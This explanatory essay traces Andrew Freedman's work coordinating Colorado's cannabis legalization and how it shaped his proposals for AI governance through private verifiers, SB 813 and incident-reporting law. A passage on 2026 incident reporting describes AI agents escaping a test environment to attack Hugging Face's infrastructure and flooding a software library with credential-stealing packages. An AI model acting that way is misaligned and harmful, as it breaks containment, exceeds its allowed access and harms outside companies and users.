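# Andrew Freedman on what Colorado's cannabis legalization teaches about governing AI

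## Freedman's work in Colorado and how he came to AI

Colorado was the first US state where shops could sell cannabis to any adult. Sales began on January 1, 2014, almost fourteen months after voters approved legalization. In February 2014, the governor appointed Andrew Freedman, a lawyer, to coordinate the state agencies' work on it. Freedman held the post until January 2017. He later co-founded Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checking of AI systems, and he has cited Colorado when explaining how he thinks governments should deal with AI. His central claim is roughly that rules for a new industry will miss things nobody foresaw, so the system that produces those rules has to let officials find and correct the gaps.

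How far his experience supports that claim depends partly on which stretch of the work he saw, and he missed the beginning.

### What Amendment 64 required

The legal basis for the market was Amendment 64, a ballot measure that changed the state constitution. The Colorado Secretary of State's *2012 State Ballot Information Booklet* (2012) reports that voters approved it on November 6, 2012, by 1,383,140 to 1,116,894, or about 55 percent. Governor John Hickenlooper and the state's attorney general had both opposed it.

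Colorado's *Amendment 64* allowed people aged 21 and over to possess up to an ounce of cannabis and grow up to six plants at home. Using cannabis in public and driving under its influence stayed illegal. The measure created licenses for growers, product manufacturers, testing laboratories and shops, and let any city or county ban these businesses. It required the state's Department of Revenue to write rules on licensing, security, sales to minors, labeling, health standards, advertising and penalties. Everything the measure legalized remained a crime under federal law.

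The drafters wrote strict deadlines into the constitution because they expected the state to delay, according to John Hudak's *Colorado's Rollout of Legal Marijuana Is Succeeding*, a July 2014 report for the Brookings Institution. The Department of Revenue had to adopt its rules by July 1, 2013, start taking license applications on October 1, and decide each one within 90 days. As a penalty for lateness, applicants could go to their city or county instead if the department adopted no rules or had issued no licenses by January 1, 2014. A business licensed that way would be outside the department's regulation and enforcement for the term of its license.

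The amendment also barred the Department of Revenue from writing rules that made a cannabis business "unreasonably impracticable" to run. The text defined this as requiring so much money, time or risk that a reasonably prudent businessperson would not bother. Regulators could tighten their rules later, but they could not use them to shut down the industry.

### From the vote to the first sales

Colorado voters had already legalized medical cannabis in 2000, and since 2010 the state had licensed the businesses that grew and sold it. The medical cannabis system had a poor reputation. Hudak writes that its enforcement division had problems with leadership, administration and funding, which a 2013 audit made public.

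Hickenlooper appointed a task force to plan how to carry out Amendment 64 on December 10, 2012, the day it became part of the constitution. *Lessons Learned from the Governor's Task Force to Implement Amendment 64* (Kamin, 2013), by a law professor who sat on the task force, puts its standing membership at 24. Freedman's own office later used that number, and it is a better figure than Hudak's 34. The members included campaigners for and against the amendment, regulators, doctors, police, employers and people from the medical cannabis industry. They had less than three months, and their report came out in March 2013. It ran to 165 pages and made 58 recommendations, according to the local blog NederMayor (2013).

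A joint committee of the legislature then turned the recommendations into bills. Jack Finlaw, the governor's chief counsel, who had co-chaired the task force, gave the fullest account of what followed in his testimony to the US Senate that autumn, *Written Statement of Jack Finlaw* (Finlaw, 2013). He says the legislature passed three implementing bills in early May and the governor signed them on May 28. The Department of Revenue then had less than five weeks until its constitutional deadline.

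The Colorado Department of Revenue met the deadline by issuing emergency rules, the state's first for recreational cannabis, on July 1, and immediately began work on permanent ones. The official chronology in its *Permanent Rules Related to the Colorado Retail Marijuana Code* (2013) matches Finlaw's. The department set up five working groups of officials, industry members, child protection advocates and specialists such as toxicologists. It gave formal notice of the permanent rules on July 15, held hearings on August 20 and 21, took written comments until August 27, and issued the rules on September 9, ten weeks after the emergency version.

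The permanent rules filled 141 pages. They covered licensing, transport, labels and advertising, and required seed-to-sale tracking, an inventory system that records legal cannabis from plant to purchase. The state knew about some of the gaps in the rules. Finlaw told the senators that the rules did not limit how much growers could produce, because regulators could not choose sensible limits until they understood the size of the market. The department planned to study the market and then revisit the question. Finlaw also pointed out that state regulators had no authority over cannabis that people grew at home, or over the "caregivers" who grew it for medical patients.

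Colorado settled the taxes last. The amendment called for a tax on wholesale cannabis, but state law required a separate vote to impose one. In November 2013 voters approved Proposition AA, which added a 15 percent excise tax and a 10 percent sales tax. Shops opened on January 1.

Freedman arrived the following month. By then Colorado had its constitutional provision, three implementing statutes, a second edition of its rules and several weeks of sales. Officials were also already practicing what he would later recommend to others, iterative regulation, in which they plan to revise rules often as problems and evidence appear. They had issued emergency rules and replaced them within weeks, and had left production limits blank until there was data. Freedman inherited that approach from Finlaw, the Department of Revenue and the task force. His first-hand experience is in running and repairing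 a new regime, not in designing one against a deadline.

### The coordination office

Freedman's background made him an unlikely choice. After Harvard Law School, he had worked on Hickenlooper's first campaign for governor, served as chief of staff to the lieutenant governor, and run a campaign for a school tax that voters rejected. He knew so little about cannabis that he first visited a growing facility after taking the job, according to Governing's 2017 profile, *For This Pot Guy, States Are His Biggest Customers*. The governor's chief of staff saw some advantage in this because the state wanted someone both sides would regard as neutral. Freedman has never said publicly how he voted on Amendment 64.

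Freedman's title was director of marijuana coordination, though the press preferred "marijuana czar." He had to solve an administrative problem. In No Joe Schmo's *The Marijuana Czar of Colorado* (2016), an interview from his time in office, he recalled that about ten departments had serious cannabis questions and nobody knew who was answering them. Freedman and McKinley's *The Implementation of Amendments 20 & 64*, a 2015 slide presentation, shows nine departments: revenue, public safety, transportation, education, agriculture, human services, regulatory agencies, public health and environment, and health care policy and financing. So many were involved because legal cannabis raised questions about pesticides, school suspensions, impaired driving and addiction treatment as well as shops.

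Freedman ran policy meetings with the governor's staff twice a month, dealt with outside groups, and was the governor's point person on cannabis for the federal government, the press and other states. He could speak for the governor, which in his view separated him from most policy "czars," who have a title and little else. The Department of Revenue, not Freedman, made the rules, and its Marijuana Enforcement Division licensed and policed the businesses. Anything that needed a statute had to go through the legislature.

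Freedman's longest fight, over how many plants medical patients and their caregivers could grow, showed the limits of his office's influence. Colorado allowed them up to 99 plants with a doctor's note, and criminal groups were using the allowance to supply other states. Freedman wanted a lower limit, but all he could do was keep trying to persuade people. Four attempts at legislation failed amid objections from patients and caregivers before lawmakers unanimously agreed on a limit of 12 in 2017.

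It is hard to say how much credit Freedman deserves for Colorado's early administrative success. In his report, Hudak calls the rollout largely successful and gives the coordination office part of the credit, but he spends more time on the governor, the task force and the rebuilt enforcement division. Freedman had been in the job for only five months when the report appeared. Hudak also became his business partner in 2017, which makes the report a little less useful as independent evidence, although he wrote it more than two years before their firm existed. In a 2017 Westword interview, *Andrew Freedman on Legalization and His Time as Colorado’s Marijuana Czar*, Freedman credited the coordination partly to having a coordinator but more to the agency heads, who had decided to "hold hands and do this together."

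Freedman left in January 2017, with the office due to close that June. "Essential coordinating roles should not be a long-term position," he told The Cannabist (2017), and he thought the remaining work already belonged to the departments. Hickenlooper apparently came to disagree. In July 2018, as Westword's *Colorado’s New Marijuana Director Has MED Roots* reported, he appointed Dominique Mendiola of the enforcement division to the same post, and she kept it for the rest of his term. The Governing profile had wrongly predicted that Freedman, the first director of marijuana coordination, would also be the last.

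### From cannabis consulting to Fathom

Hickenlooper's office had already taken calls from more than 25 states seeking advice. Freedman set up a consulting firm, Freedman & Koski, with Hudak and with Lewis Koski, who had run Colorado's enforcement division. It worked mainly for governments and turned away businesses that grew or sold cannabis. Within five months it had contracts with Florida, Ohio and Los Angeles County.

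He later became a partner at Forbes Tate Partners, a Washington public affairs firm, where he led its coalition work in technology and newly regulated industries, according to the biography accompanying CSIS's *A New Vision for Advancing AI Governance with Andrew Freedman* (2025). He also led the Coalition for Cannabis Policy, Education, and Regulation, an industry-funded group that pressed for federal rules on cannabis. His work had by then largely shifted from running one state's system to getting organizations with different interests to support a common policy.

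Fathom started in 2024. Freedman described its origins in *Private Governance*, a July 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he appeared with Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. The founders expected AI to break many social arrangements, including governance, and wanted an organization that would find ideas for repairing them and help put those ideas into practice. They began with polling and meetings across industry and civil society. Freedman said nearly everyone they met wanted some governance of AI, and most doubted both detailed top-down rules and leaving governance to the AI companies.

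That search led them to Hadfield, who had been working on an alternative for years. She calls it a regulatory market, in which government sets the outcomes it wants and approved private regulators compete to achieve them. Fathom adopted the idea and sponsored a California bill based on it, SB 813. So Freedman got the design of his AI proposal from Hadfield, and his experience with cannabis in Colorado gave him a reason to find it attractive.

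### Where he has compared cannabis and AI

For someone whose biography invites the comparison so plainly, Freedman has made it in public only a few times.

Freedman develops the comparison between cannabis and AI only in the Cognitive Revolution interview, where he spends about two minutes of a nearly two-hour conversation on it. Hadfield had just argued that legislatures and agencies move too slowly to write detailed rules for AI. Freedman added that cannabis was "a much simpler policy than AI is ever gonna be," yet it had seemed to touch every area of Colorado law. He said the system was strongest when the state kept revising it. His only example was edibles, which are food and drink containing THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis. They caused problems the state had not anticipated, so it changed the rules. He thinks it is wrong to suppose that anyone can predict AI well enough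 to write guardrails that will still make sense six months later. He likes Hadfield's model because independent experts could keep deciding what good practice looks like.

The argument is that if officials could not foresee the trouble with a cannabis cookie, they have little hope of foreseeing what AI systems will do, which is harder. That is a reason to want rules that can change quickly, but no particular reason to want private bodies to change them, since in Colorado legislators and civil servants rewrote the rules. Freedman did not offer Colorado as a model for private rule-making. When the host asked what existing arrangement the proposal most resembled, his favorite comparison was Underwriters Laboratories, the company whose safety mark appears on electrical goods.

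Later in the interview he said he came from a world in which he had seen "all ceilings become floors," meaning that companies treat even well-intended rules as boxes to tick. He may have been thinking of cannabis, but he didn't say so, and it is safer to read the remark as a view about regulation in general.

Freedman drew a different lesson in an earlier talk, *Campaigns in Emerging Issues*, which he gave in September 2024 for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does research on AI safety. According to the two-line summary on FAR.AI's page, he drew on cannabis regulation for lessons in building unlikely coalitions around AI governance. The page has no transcript, and the summary doesn't specify which coalitions he meant or how he thought the lessons would carry over.

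Two podcasts from 2025 add little. The CSIS event page describes a discussion of Fathom, SB 813 and private governance but doesn't mention cannabis. Fathom's *Can AI Be Privately Regulated*, a page about Freedman's appearance on The Dynamist, introduces him as Colorado's first director of marijuana coordination but gives no further detail about that work.

Freedman believed in revising policy before he became interested in AI. In the 2017 Westword interview, which was entirely about cannabis, he called Colorado "version 1.0" and said that being first had given officials "an opportunity to be wrong." He thought governments should admit that a decision is only their best answer for now and change it when the data supports a different one. The interview took place some seven years before Fathom existed, so he did not invent the lesson to promote a bill about AI.

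## Revising rules as evidence arrives

In the 2025 interview, Freedman gives one example of iterative regulation, Colorado's rules on edibles. The state kept revising them for four years, from the first permanent version in September 2013 to a ban on certain shapes in October 2017. This history supports his view that rules need revision, but it gives less support to the idea that nobody could have foreseen the problems, and hardly any to the idea that good data drove the revisions.

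### The rules at launch

The permanent rules that the Colorado Department of Revenue issued in 2013 did include safeguards against people eating too much THC. No package could hold more than 100 milligrams. The label had to state that a standard serving contained no more than 10 milligrams, and manufacturers had to spread the THC evenly through the food. Packaging had to be child-resistant. Laboratory potency tests were optional, but a manufacturer that skipped them had to print a warning to "consume with caution."

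The rules did not require manufacturers to show where one serving ended and the next began. A single cookie could legally contain ten servings, and the buyer had to estimate a tenth of it. Products this strong had carried over from the medical market. According to CBS News' *Colorado Tightening Edible Pot Rules*, sellers said medical customers with a high tolerance would not buy anything under 100 milligrams.

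Many of the new customers had no tolerance, and beginners can easily misjudge edibles. THC in the blood peaks one to two hours after a person swallows it, compared with five to ten minutes after smoking, so someone who feels nothing after half an hour may reasonably conclude that the dose was too small.

### A death and the hospital figures

A 19-year-old college student from Wyoming made that mistake in March 2014, the third month of legal sales. He died in Denver after eating a cannabis cookie. In *Death Following Ingestion of an Edible Marijuana Product*, Hancock-Allen, Barker and colleagues (2015) pieced together what happened from the police and autopsy reports.

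A 23-year-old friend had bought the cookies. The label listed 65 milligrams of THC, or 6.5 servings, and the clerk told the two men to cut each cookie into six pieces and eat one at a time. The student ate one piece, felt nothing, and ate the rest 30 to 60 minutes later, for a total of more than six times the recommended amount. Over the next two hours, his speech became erratic and he turned hostile. Then he jumped from a fourth-floor balcony. The autopsy listed cannabis intoxication as a chief contributing factor, and toxicology tests found no other drugs.

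The store gave police its 67 remaining cookies of the same brand, and tests found their THC within the legal limits. The friend should not have shared a cookie with someone under 21, but the cookie met the state's potency rules. Stricter enforcement of those rules would not have helped, so Colorado had to change them.

Figures on wider harm came out over the following years. Two sets concern children:

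- The regional poison center handled nine cannabis cases involving children in 2009 and 47 in 2015, according to the medical review *Legalized Cannabis in Colorado Emergency Departments*. Cases grew by an average of 34 percent a year in Colorado and 19 percent in the rest of the country.
- At one children's hospital, the same review puts cannabis-related visits by children under ten at 1.2 per 100,000 population in the two years before legalization and 2.3 after it. The median patient was 2.4 years old. Edibles accounted for 30 cases, or 48 percent, and nine children went to intensive care.

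Among patients of all ages, emergency visits with possible cannabis exposure rose from an average of 739 per 100,000 in 2010–2013 to 956 after legalization, according to state health department figures in Campus Safety's *Colorado Report Finds Increase in Hospital Visits from Marijuana Exposure* (2016).

The figures for children are more convincing, because a two-year-old in intensive care after eating an infused brownie has clearly been harmed, while "possible exposure" could include an adult who had used cannabis but came in about something else. But the poison-center comparison starts five years before the shops opened, and cases were rising nationally too, so retail sales probably made an existing problem worse.

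Regulators had very little of this evidence when they acted. In August 2014 Lewis Koski, then the state's marijuana enforcement director, told the public radio station WFDD that there was "anecdotal evidence" of poorly informed customers. That October the state had no statewide count of children who had eaten cannabis by accident. One Denver-area hospital had reported nine admissions, but it was unclear whether the products were commercial or homemade. In 2016 the Colorado Department of Public Safety (2016), which was legally required to study the effects of Amendment 64, still had mostly data from before commercial sales and thought it was too early to draw conclusions.

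### The revised rules and the failed ban

The Department of Revenue issued emergency rules on edibles on August 1, 2014, within five months of the student's death and without waiting for statistics. It then set out the lasting version in its revised code (Colorado Department of Revenue, 2014). Manufacturers had to mark each 10-milligram serving on the food itself, so that a reasonable person could "intuitively determine" how much to eat, and each serving had to break off easily. If a product could not be divided that way, the whole unit could contain only 10 milligrams. The 100-milligram cap stayed. The department first set a compliance date of November 1, 2014, then moved it to February 1, 2015. By mid-2015, state-certified laboratories were also testing batches for potency before sale.

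Freedman told Westword that the change forced manufacturers to destroy equipment they had just spent millions of dollars on and buy more. He thought they accepted this because the state had consulted them throughout.

The state health department wanted to go much further, and in October 2014 it told regulators to allow only hard lozenges and tinctures, which are liquid extracts. That would have taken cookies, brownies and chocolates off the shelves. CBS News' *Colorado Proposes Edible Pot Ban, Then Retreats* reports that the industry was furious and that members of the working group reviewing the idea raised legal concerns, since Amendment 64 had legalized retail cannabis in all forms. A doctor at Children's Hospital Colorado worried that people would make their own edibles without knowing what they were doing.

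The department retreated within hours. CBS News' *Edible Pot Ban Off Table, Work Continues On Limits* reported that the department said it had offered a medical opinion, not a policy recommendation. Its deputy director, Karin McGowan, said the proposal might have been a nice one "if the horse wasn't already out of the barn." Fortune (2014) reported that in November the department was preparing a milder plan, under which the state would approve each edible before it reached the market.

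Colorado eventually regulated what edibles look like. The Colorado General Assembly (2014) had already ordered regulators to write rules by January 1, 2016, requiring a standard symbol on edibles where practicable. The August 2014 emergency rules would have made manufacturers shape, stamp or otherwise mark the food, but the state postponed that requirement until it had a symbol, according to the trade site Ganjapreneur. The marking requirement took effect in October 2016. A ban on edibles shaped like people, animals or fruit followed in October 2017, after the legislature passed another law.

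The serving-size rule began to apply to manufacturers 13 months after the first legal sales, the symbol requirement after 33 months, and the ban on shapes after 45 months. The Department of Revenue could make the serving-size rule, the quickest of the three, by itself.

Some evidence suggests that the early changes helped. In February 2017 the state health department reported fewer cannabis-related emergency visits, poison-center calls and accidental exposures among children, according to the Marijuana Policy Project's *Annual Colorado Government Report on Marijuana-related Health Concerns Highlights Several ‘Encouraging Trends’* (2017). The Marijuana Policy Project campaigns for legalization, so it had an incentive to publicize good news. The decline also followed several rule changes and much publicity about edibles, so nobody can say which mattered most.

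### What Freedman would have done differently

Freedman reviewed his record in 2017, after leaving office. He said that if he were starting over, he would collect far more data, go slow on edibles and bring in more public health experts.

Freedman's best example of missed data was seed-to-sale tracking. He thought officials could have used it to see that edibles were selling fast in tourist areas, and that fixes that took 18 months or more could then have come sooner. Under the 2013 rules, businesses tagged their inventory and had to reconcile their records with the state's system daily, so the state could in principle see which kinds of products were selling and where. Shops in tourist areas serve many people who have never tried an edible, and the student who died was from out of state.

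Sales records could not have shown that anyone was getting sick. A surge in sales of edibles near hotels would have been a reason to call local hospitals, but the government would have needed to assign someone to watch for it. Freedman told Westword that states should think hard in advance about all the uses of a tracking system, including public health.

He also regretted that Colorado lacked baseline data. The state had no good figures on driving while high from before legalization, so it could not tell how much had changed. Schools recorded drug suspensions without separating out cannabis. He suggested that states leave a year between the decision to legalize and the start of sales, and use that year to train police officers and gather data.

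Going slow on edibles is a different kind of advice, because it means restricting a product based on a prediction, before there is evidence of harm. Freedman generally thinks officials predict badly, but in this case a prediction was possible. Hancock-Allen and colleagues cite research on swallowed THC from as early as 1973. The delay that surprised the student was established pharmacology, even if few people had thought about what it meant for a cookie sold to tourists.

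Freedman's wish for more public health experts is sensible, but Colorado did have some relevant expertise. Specialists in toxicology and pharmacology sat on the working groups that helped write the 2013 rules, and those rules still let a manufacturer put ten servings in an unmarked cookie.

Caution also has to come early, because starting with loose rules and tightening them later is difficult. Freedman told Westword that once an industry gets moving in a direction, people have capital invested in it and "it's really hard to change." Companies also gain lobbying power and expertise they lacked at the start. The health department ran into this problem when it proposed its ban after nine months of legal sales.

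### Youth use and the argument for waiting

Freedman took a nearly opposite lesson from the dispute over teenage use. Opponents of legalization had predicted that more teenagers would use cannabis. The main evidence came from the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a federal household survey that estimates the share of 12- to 17-year-olds in each state who used cannabis in the past month. State estimates combine two years of interviews to get a large enough sample.

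Colorado's rate in the survey was 11.16 percent in 2012–2013. Parents Opposed to Pot, a group that campaigns against legalization, cited that figure as the rate for 2013. The next estimate, for 2013–2014, was 12.56 percent. Critics attacked state officials, who replied that the increase was not statistically significant. The officials were right about the statistics, because the survey includes only a few hundred Colorado teenagers a year, and a change of 1.4 percentage points in a sample that small can easily be chance. The rate then fell to 11.13 percent in 2014–2015, about where it had started, and to 9.08 percent in 2015–2016.

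Freedman concluded that officials should be patient with early numbers. If Colorado had responded to the 2014 figure with an emergency crackdown on shops, the rate would probably have fallen anyway, and the state would have credited the crackdown for a decline it didn't cause.

This kind of patience would have been a mistake with edibles. A regulator who waited for a statistically significant rise in poison-center calls would have left the unmarked cookies on sale for another year or two. The two lessons conflict unless officials can tell which kind of problem they have. With edibles, they knew how the harm happened, could trace it to a particular product, and had a specific remedy. The youth figure was a small change in a noisy average with many possible causes. It makes sense to act quickly on the first kind of evidence and wait on the second, but that takes judgment, which officials can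 lack even if they are committed to revising rules frequently.

### The same argument about AI

In a July 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Freedman warned that AI guardrails would be out of date in six months, so he wanted independent experts to keep revising them. Later he gave the example of a law that separates large AI developers from small ones by how much computing they use. He said that wherever legislators draw that line today, it will not make sense tomorrow.

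In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Freedman made the case without mentioning cannabis. One of his precedents is the railroads, which set up North America's time zones in 1883, 35 years before the federal government wrote them into law. He reports that participants at the Ashby Workshops, a meeting of more than 180 people from business, government, universities and nonprofits, worried that rules built around today's AI would soon be out of date. He concludes that governance must leave room for mistakes and provide a way to fix them.

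Under his proposal, independent verification organizations (IVOs) would do most of the revising. These are private bodies, approved and overseen by government, that check AI systems or their developers. Fathom's 2025 papers call them multistakeholder regulatory organizations. The essay also shows some of the patience he had in Colorado, since Fathom decided not to propose a new liability system for AI until people know what they are dealing with.

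Freedman is aware that AI lacks some of the data needed to revise rules as evidence arrives. Where AI can be compared with humans, as in driving, he thinks government can set a clear target, such as fewer crashes. But he told the podcast that some AI harms will be entirely new and that some areas have no system for reporting incidents.

He also worried about rules that would make the data worse. The host described a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to make companies liable for near misses, cases in which negligence could have caused a disaster but did not. Freedman said he did not know the proposal well, but he worried that companies would stop reporting near misses and would divide up information so that few employees knew all of it. They might also do less red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, because the more a company knew, the more it could be liable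 for.

This is a good objection to liability for near misses, but not to a duty to report them. A government can require the report and promise not to punish the company for what is in it.

### What AI regulators had to work with in 2026

Regulators can revise rules frequently only if they can measure a harm, someone collects the measurements, and someone has the power to act on them. With edibles, Colorado could count milligrams and hospital visits. The state was slow to gather the data, but its Department of Revenue could issue an emergency rule without going back to the legislature. AI regulators in 2026 partly meet these conditions.

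The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay." The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the weak point is the definition of "serious incident." The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote it for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models.

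For example, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Nobody was hurt and nothing physical broke, so on a literal reading of the rules OpenAI may not have had to report it. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches count, but the guidelines are not binding. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the attack. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

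The Commission alone enforces the EU's rules for these models, and it can amend its guidelines without new legislation. That gives it something like the Colorado Department of Revenue's ability to move quickly. It is still unclear whether companies must report near misses or incidents that involve only unreleased models.

California is further behind. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In its recommendations for amending the law, the Institute for Law & AI notes that most of the law's incident categories apply only after physical harm. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or injury. The category for catastrophic risk requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.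 If an AI agent escapes and attacks another company's computers, that often won't count as a critical safety incident.

An incident exposed a large gap in SB 53 about six months after the law took effect, close to what Freedman predicted. The law's computing threshold also has the problem he described. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and public data does not establish whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack reached that level. SB 53's drafters did foresee loss of control, since they listed it, but they made the mistake of requiring that someone be hurt first. Colorado's edibles rule had failed in a similar way, because regulators knew the right serving size but did not make manufacturers mark it.

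California also lacks a regulator with the power to respond. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report, and a developer has to supply little more than a date and a short description. In order N-9-26, the governor told another state agency to recommend amendments, including a broader definition of reportable incidents. The Institute for Law & AI wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to add categories of reportable incidents by regulation, compel records and testimony, and receive reports of near misses. The Institute also wants developers to be required to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would partly address Freedman's worry that companies will avoid looking for them.

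SB 813, the 2026 California law that provides for independent verification, is meant to supply experts who can revise standards faster than a legislature, but they will need evidence to do so. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 lets officials share incident reports with lawmakers and other parts of state and federal government, but it does not include private verifiers among the recipients. Hadfield expects verifiers to do well without those reports because she thinks AI companies will show more to a private body under contract than to a government. Even if she is right, a verifier would learn mainly about its own clients, whereas Colorado's tracking system covered every licensed shop in the state.

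## Involving industry while keeping the checkers independent

Colorado let the cannabis industry help shape its rules, but the government kept the power to make and enforce them. Freedman's plan for AI gives private bodies a much larger role. They would write the detailed standards and check whether AI companies meet them, and those companies would pay their fees. The plan depends on whether these bodies can stay independent of the companies that pay them.

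### Consultation in Colorado

Colorado's task force and working groups together included people from the cannabis industry, police, doctors and opponents of legalization. These groups could only advise, and the Department of Revenue wrote the rules.

Freedman thinks consulting the industry made it more cooperative, as when edibles manufacturers accepted the costly serving-size rule. But the law required them to follow it, so their compliance is weak evidence of goodwill.

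Freedman blamed investment rather than consultation for making an industry hard to redirect. But the two are difficult to separate, because the businesses a state consults are the ones with money at stake. Manufacturers accepted marking cannabis cookies, but the industry fought the proposal to remove them from stores. Consultation probably works best for changes that leave the business intact.

Freedman gave a 2024 talk for FAR.AI on building unlikely coalitions, and its summary opens with the question of how "strange bedfellows" can shape AI policy. Colorado's task force fits that description, though he may have had a different alliance in mind.

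AI safety groups supported Fathom's bill, SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing that July. Some AI developers were more open to outside checks than the trade associations were. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed an Illinois bill requiring large developers to hire third-party auditors every year.

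### Why Freedman distrusts checklists

Freedman expects companies to respond better to private standards than to top-down government rules. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that a company hands a government rule to its compliance department, which works out which boxes to tick without interfering with the business unit. He called a standard that independent experts set and apply across an industry the "brass ring" that companies would start reaching for.

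It isn't obvious why a compliance department would treat the experts' standard differently. Hadfield gave a better reason to expect improvement. She said much of AI governance consists of required processes, such as keeping logs, and nobody has tested whether they work. She would judge regulation by its results. If she is right, measuring what a standard achieves matters more than who writes it.

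Freedman distrusts detailed government rules that companies can treat as a checklist item, and Colorado's serving-size rule was one of them. But it addressed a real defect, because officials knew exactly what they wanted manufacturers to do. AI regulators often don't know exactly what they want companies to do, which is the stronger argument for letting experts experiment.

### How independent verification would work

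Hadfield used factory pollution to explain her regulatory market. In the 1970s style of regulation, government tells a factory which equipment to install in its smokestack. Under performance-based regulation, government limits the pollution and the factory decides how to meet the limit. In a regulatory market, government still sets the limit, but independent firms, which can be nonprofits, compete to find the best way to meet it. Each factory must choose one of these firms as its regulator.

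Freedman's version for AI, which he set out in the interview and in an essay for Fathom, begins as a voluntary scheme. With self-driving cars, it would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, for example that self-driving cars must crash less often than human drivers.
2. The government approves verifiers. Applicants must show that they are independent of the industry and have technical and legal credibility. In the 2025 proposal, the state attorney general would license them.
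3. A car company volunteers. It chooses a verifier, gives it the information it needs, and earns a certificate by meeting its standard. The certificate helps the company if someone later sues. The verifier keeps monitoring the company and can revoke the certificate.
4. The verifier reports results. It tries to show the government that the cars it certified crash less than they otherwise would, and less than cars that rival verifiers certified.
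5. The government withdraws approval from verifiers that do poor work, and their clients move to better ones.

The fourth step is supposed to produce a "race to the top," in which verifiers compete to make AI safer. The results would be hard to judge fairly because careful companies are more likely to volunteer, and their cars might crash less even if the verifier contributed nothing. The government would need to compare similar companies, or the same company before and after certification.

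Hadfield originally wanted to require companies to hire an approved regulator, but she supported a voluntary start because there are too few verifiers to serve everyone. Freedman also likes using lawsuits as the incentive, because companies then reveal which harms they expect to pay for. If the leading AI companies think nobody will ever sue over some harm, a certificate covering it has no value to them. That helps concentrate effort, but a serious risk could go unchecked because no lawsuit seems likely. Freedman accepts that some harms are too large for this model.

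### Whether a verifier can afford to say no

Freedman said that AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, should not provide a verifier's seed money. He also proposed that the government examine each verifier's finances to make sure it can refuse certification and stay in business. For example, he said, a verifier that must certify four out of five labs to survive will find a way to do so.

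To see how this could happen, suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier costs $7.5 million a year to run and has five labs as clients, each of which pays $2 million only if it passes. If four pass, the verifier earns $8 million and covers its costs. If three pass, it earns $6 million and loses $1.5 million. So when two labs deserve to fail, the verifier has a strong financial reason to pass one of them anyway.

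California has banned that kind of fee. The enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets verifiers charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates" but bars payment that depends on the result. The verifier in the example would now earn $10 million no matter how many labs it failed.

The pressure returns when contracts come up for renewal. If the two labs that failed take their business elsewhere, the verifier's income drops to $6 million and it again loses $1.5 million a year. It could cover the first year's loss from its earlier $2.5 million surplus, if it had saved the money. A government reviewing the verifier's finances would therefore need to look at its fees, its reserves and how easily it could replace a client.

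SB 813 does not specifically require such a review, and it does not ban seed money from labs. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to consider whether a verifier manages its conflicts of interest and is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The agency could include both of Freedman's safeguards in its detailed criteria.

### Objections to the model

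The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, worried that AI companies would choose the cheapest and most permissive verifier. Verifiers would then compete for business by being lenient. In *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026) also discussed the risk of a "race to the bottom."

Freedman replied that verifiers must know they can lose their approval very quickly. He wanted the state to have the money to investigate complaints fully. He also hoped several states or countries would approve the same verifiers, so that if one withdrew its approval, the others would start asking questions. Hadfield said the system would be only as good as the government's capacity to oversee it.

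That answer brings back part of the problem the model is meant to solve. Hadfield and Freedman want private verifiers partly because governments lack the expertise and speed to supervise AI companies. Supervising a few verifiers should be easier than supervising every AI company, but officials would still need enough expertise to recognize a bad test. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman accept that only government can do some things.

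Labenz also brought up the example of credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these private companies gave high ratings to bonds built from risky mortgages, and the bonds' sellers paid for the ratings. He worked in financial services at the time and thought the industry had completely captured the agencies.

Hadfield said the comparison misses an important difference. Government created demand for ratings by requiring them, protected rating agencies from liability for what they said, and did not oversee their performance. Under her model, the government would watch verifiers closely and could take away their licenses. SB 813 also gives verifiers no immunity from lawsuits.

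Her answer is stronger on oversight than on money. In her model, too, the company under examination chooses and pays the examiner. She defends the payments because testing AI is expensive, and nonprofits doing it under contract had told her they needed more resources. It could also take years to discover that a verifier is bad at checking for rare disasters, just as the ratings looked reasonable until the housing market fell.

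Labenz said Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, feared standards so burdensome that only the biggest companies could meet them and get the legal benefit. Freedman replied that verifiers could set easier requirements for low-risk products. Ten developers building a limited application would not need the same checks as a company about to put its software into 10,000 vehicles. He also thought certification would help startups, because large customers currently have little reason to trust an unknown company's safety claims.

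Freedman is probably right that verifiers can adjust their standards more easily than a legislature can. But a verifier can also use that freedom to be lenient and claim it is matching the standards to the risk, so the government would have to check that the easier requirements go to less dangerous products.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objected that AI safety claims still rested on tests that companies ran themselves or bought from vendors they selected. It proposed a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and help fund them.

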